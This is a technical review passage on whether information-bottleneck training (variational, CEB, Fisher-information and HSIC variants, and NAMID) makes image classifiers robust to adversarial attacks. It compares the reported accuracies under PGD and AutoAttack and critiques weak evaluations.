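On MNIST, the bottleneck lowered the error on clean digits from 1.38% to 1.13%. Error rose sharply when the information fell below $\log_2 10=3.3$ bits, at which point the features can no longer distinguish ten classes. The best networks kept 10 to 100 bits by this measure, several times the amount needed to identify the digit. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack, ordinary networks scored 0% and bottleneck networks did much better over a broad range of $\beta$. But some robustness remained as $\beta$ approached zero, where there is almost no pressure to compress, so compression can't explain that part of the result. Alemi and colleagues attribute it to the shape of their classifier, which is approximately quadratic.

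They also placed a bottleneck on top of a pre-trained ImageNet network. At $\beta=0.01$ it reached 80.12% accuracy with about 45 bits, compared with 78.87% and over 10,000 bits at $\beta=0$. The bit counts are upper bounds. These bounds are loose for the training images, since a million equally likely images have an entropy of only 20 bits.

The attack on the ImageNet network targeted the label "soccer ball" for 30 correctly classified pictures. It failed to produce that label for 13 of them, but made the network misclassify all 30. The average perturbation had an $\ell_2$ length of 43.3, compared with 6.5 for the same network without a bottleneck. The longer perturbations could mean that the decision boundary was further away, or that the attack did not find a short path to it. The experiments included no adversarial training, and their only other attack was single-step FGSM.

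### Stronger attacks on bottleneck networks

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) re-tested this method and its successor, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB). The team included Alexander Alemi, who led the original work. In 2020, Ian Fischer and Alemi had reported that CEB networks could outperform adversarially trained ones under PGD attacks with no loss of clean accuracy.

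CEB penalises only detail within classes, the term $I(X;Z\mid Y)$. It compares an image's features with a bell curve for the image's own class, centred at $\mu_y$. All the curves have standard deviation 1, so the divergence simplifies and the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log q(y\mid z)\big]+\frac{e^{-\rho}}{2}\,\|\mu(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the image's features and a larger $\rho$ means a weaker penalty. This is the centre loss with noise added to the features. Discarding detail within a class and packing the class around a centre are therefore the same operation here, and compact classes had already failed under stronger attacks.

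On MNIST, some variational bottleneck networks kept their accuracy well above 10%, the rate for random guessing, under FGSM with a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should beat random guessing, and FGSM must have missed changes that would have worked. Under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.2, repeated restarts drove the accuracy of these networks to zero. With a budget of 0.1 and enough restarts, they were less robust than the ordinary network.

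The first test on CIFAR-10 used 20-step PGD with one start. Some networks trained without any defence scored above the 45.8% accuracy reported for an adversarially trained ResNet, which shows that the attack was unreliable. Korshunova and colleagues then combined two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, each with five restarts, with a third attack that targets each wrong class in turn. The accuracy of undefended networks fell to 0%. The accuracy of CEB networks varied widely between random seeds, and the best reached 15.8%.

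This best network had a nearly flat loss surface around test images, so the gradient was of little use to attacks on the cross-entropy. Korshunova and colleagues call the evidence for any gain over ordinary networks inconclusive. Some CEB networks were clearly better than the baseline in the hardest test, but they couldn't explain why networks trained with other seeds were not, and some of the difference may come from the attack. Even the 15.8% is far below Madry and colleagues' 44.04%.

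The team also built a small problem in which compression should help. The first feature always has the same sign as the label and a magnitude of up to 10. The second has the label's sign 90% of the time and a magnitude of up to 1. The sign of the first feature provides the one bit needed to predict the label. An attacker who can shift each feature by 1 can flip the first feature's sign on only a tenth of inputs, but can always flip the second's. The trained bottleneck classifier still used both features and was easy to fool through the second. Training didn't find the robust solution, even though the objective favoured it here.

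### Claims before and after the re-test

Qian, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, train the bottleneck on soft labels, the class probabilities that another network assigns, and report large gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, claim that a tighter bound significantly improves robustness. A tighter bound brings training closer to the true bottleneck objective, but that objective has the same value for both encoders in the odd-number example. *IB-RAR* (2023) reports gains from a bottleneck penalty both with and without adversarial training.

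The position of the bottleneck may matter too. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (2024) argues that a bottleneck in an early layer should protect less than one in a deep layer, because fewer layers come before it to separate useful information from noise.

High robustness scores achieved without adversarial training deserve particular suspicion. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models not trained for robustness to below 10%. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) studies whether a bottleneck can reduce the accuracy lost in gaining robustness, and still calls adversarial training the strongest baseline defence.

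### Penalising sensitivity directly

Mutual information ignores the scale of the input, although an attacker's budget depends on it. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, therefore add a penalty on Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution of features changes as the image changes:

$$\Phi(Z\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x\log p(Z\mid x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

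For a single feature $Z=aX+\text{noise}$, where the noise has standard deviation 1, the Fisher information is $a^2$. Suppose $a=1$, and we then divide every input by 100. An encoder with $a=100$ produces the same features as before and carries the same mutual information. But changing the input by 0.01 now has the same effect as changing it by 1 did before, and the Fisher information has risen from 1 to 10,000.

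Pensia and colleagues prove that a limit on Fisher information also limits $I(X;Z)$, so low sensitivity implies compression. For example, if $X$ is Gaussian with variance 1, the feature above carries $\tfrac12\log(1+a^2)$ nats, which is 0.35 for $a=1$ and 4.61 for $a=100$. The converse is false. The odd-or-even encoder carries only 0.693 nats, but an attacker can flip its output at every input.

They illustrate the penalty with two Gaussian classes centred at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, with variance 2 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. The most accurate linear classifier weights the coordinates 1 to 10 and gets 99.0% of clean points right, but only 58.0% if an attacker may move each point by a distance of 1. Weighting them 1 to 2 gives 96.3% and 67.6%. In this example the Fisher penalty is the squared length of the weight vector. When the weight vector is shorter, the added noise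 dominates, which favours equal weights on both coordinates, the direction in which the class centres are furthest apart. Increasing the penalty therefore shifts the classifier towards more robust weights.

This penalty addresses how much the encoder stretches small changes, which the margin losses left out. But it averages over clean images and measures the slope only at each image, so the features may still change abruptly a little further away, within the attacker's budget. A network with masked gradients also has a small slope at clean images. Pensia and colleagues report increased robustness on synthetic data and MNIST, the dataset on which the first bottleneck results also looked best.

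### A bottleneck built from similarities

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, replace mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For every pair of images in a batch, it takes the similarity of the two inputs and the similarity of their features, and measures how strongly the two vary together. This needs no second network to estimate it. The loss is

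$$\text{cross-entropy}+\sum_{j}\Big(\lambda_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_j,X)-\lambda_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_j,Y)\Big),$$

where $Z_j$ is the output of layer $j$. The similarity of two labels is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The last term therefore rewards similar features within a class and different features between classes, much as a metric loss does.

Wang and colleagues present a proof that, for Gaussian inputs, a low $\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_j,X)$ limits how far an attack can move the output on average, but the proof has a gap. They bound the average slope of the output and then use this as a bound on the average size of the slope. If the output rises steeply at half the inputs and falls equally steeply at the others, its average slope is zero, yet small changes to the input still move the output a long way.

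Without adversarial training, the results on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on $\lambda_x$. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 with $\lambda_y=0.05$ under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The HSIC column gives the dependence between the input and the last hidden layer.

| $\lambda_x$ | HSIC | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 3.45 | 95.32 | 8.57 |
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 95.45 | 5.23 |
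| 0.005 | 11.56 | 95.44 | 23.73 |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 95.35 | 34.85 |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 95.13 | 15.80 |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 95.13 | 8.43 |

A change of 0.001 in either direction from the best setting lowers the score by 11 or 19 points. The most robust network also depends more on its input than the ordinary one, at least in this layer, so compression alone can't explain its score. The ordinary network's 8.57% suggests the attack was weak, since ordinary ResNets fell to 0% in tests by Korshunova and colleagues. On MNIST, the best setting reached only 8.33% under 40-step PGD. Wang and colleagues describe the gain without adversarial training as modest.

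They also added the penalty, computed on clean images, to three kinds of adversarial training. One of them, MART, gives more weight to images that the network already misclassifies. Each entry gives accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty, then with it, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 43.42 / 44.46 | 49.38 / 49.43 | 47.97 / 48.21 |
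| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.25 / 47.60 | 52.71 / 53.53 | 45.48 / 46.99 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 20.91 / 21.61 | 26.91 / 27.46 | 25.09 / 25.21 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 86.62 / 91.57 | 89.66 / 89.99 | 88.36 / 89.99 |

Every change is positive, and most are larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 the gains range from 0.05 to 1.5 points. In the first entry, PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy at 41.17% without the penalty and 41.80% with it. The gain is therefore 0.6 points under this attack, compared with 1.0 under AutoAttack.

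Reducing dependence on the input was harmful by itself on CIFAR-10. With TRADES on the larger network, the $\lambda_x$ term alone lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.71% to 45.33%. The label term alone gave 51.50%, and both together gave 53.53%. On MNIST, however, the $\lambda_x$ term was more effective than the label term, with 90.95% alone compared with 88.21%, and both together gave 91.57%.

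### Separating the image from the perturbation

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation* tries to keep information about the original image $X$ without keeping information about the perturbation $N$. For a network output $Z$, the paper proposes the approximation

$$I(X+N;Z)\approx I(X;Z)+I(N;Z)$$

and a defence, NAMID, that raises the first term on the right and lowers the second.

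The approximation assumes that the image and the perturbation share little of the information they carry about the output, but an attacker computes the perturbation from the image. If the attack and network use no randomness, the original image determines the perturbation, the attacked image and the output. Both $I(X+N;Z)$ and $I(X;Z)$ then equal $H(Z)$, so the approximation holds only if $I(N;Z)$ is close to zero. PGD's random starting point only weakens this objection, because the attack still follows gradients that depend on the image.

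In practice, NAMID works more like a comparison between clean and attacked outputs. It uses images that a pre-trained network classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked. One estimator learns to give high values to the clean outputs and low values to the attacked ones, and a second learns the reverse. The new classifier then trains adversarially, with an added loss that encourages attacked outputs that both estimators score like clean ones. This resembles TRADES and logit pairing, except that learned networks determine which differences between outputs are penalized.

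The experiments also directly test whether keeping more information helps. One baseline, modelled on Zhu and colleagues' method, adds mutual information maximisation on attacked images to adversarial training. The table gives percentage accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.39 | 42.38 | 39.01 |
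| With information maximisation | 80.32 | 40.76 | 36.05 |
| With NAMID | 83.41 | 44.79 | 39.26 |
| TRADES | 80.70 | 46.29 | 42.71 |
| TRADES with NAMID | 80.67 | 47.53 | 43.39 |

Maximising information lowered accuracy by about 3 points on clean images and under AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.27% to 9.87%. These results fit the identity, because a network that already trains on attacked images with labels gains nothing from a further reward for detail within classes. The evidence is limited because NAMID's developers built and tuned the baseline. It also doesn't cover Zhu and colleagues' original setting, in which the encoder has no labels and needs another training signal to keep useful features.

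Under PGD, NAMID gains 2.4 points over adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it gains only 0.25, which is within the sampling error for 10,000 images. With TRADES, the gain under AutoAttack is 0.7 points. The adversarially trained baseline is also weak. Wang and colleagues measured 43.42% under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18, over 4 points more than NAMID's 39.26%, so differences in the training recipe matter more here than the information terms.
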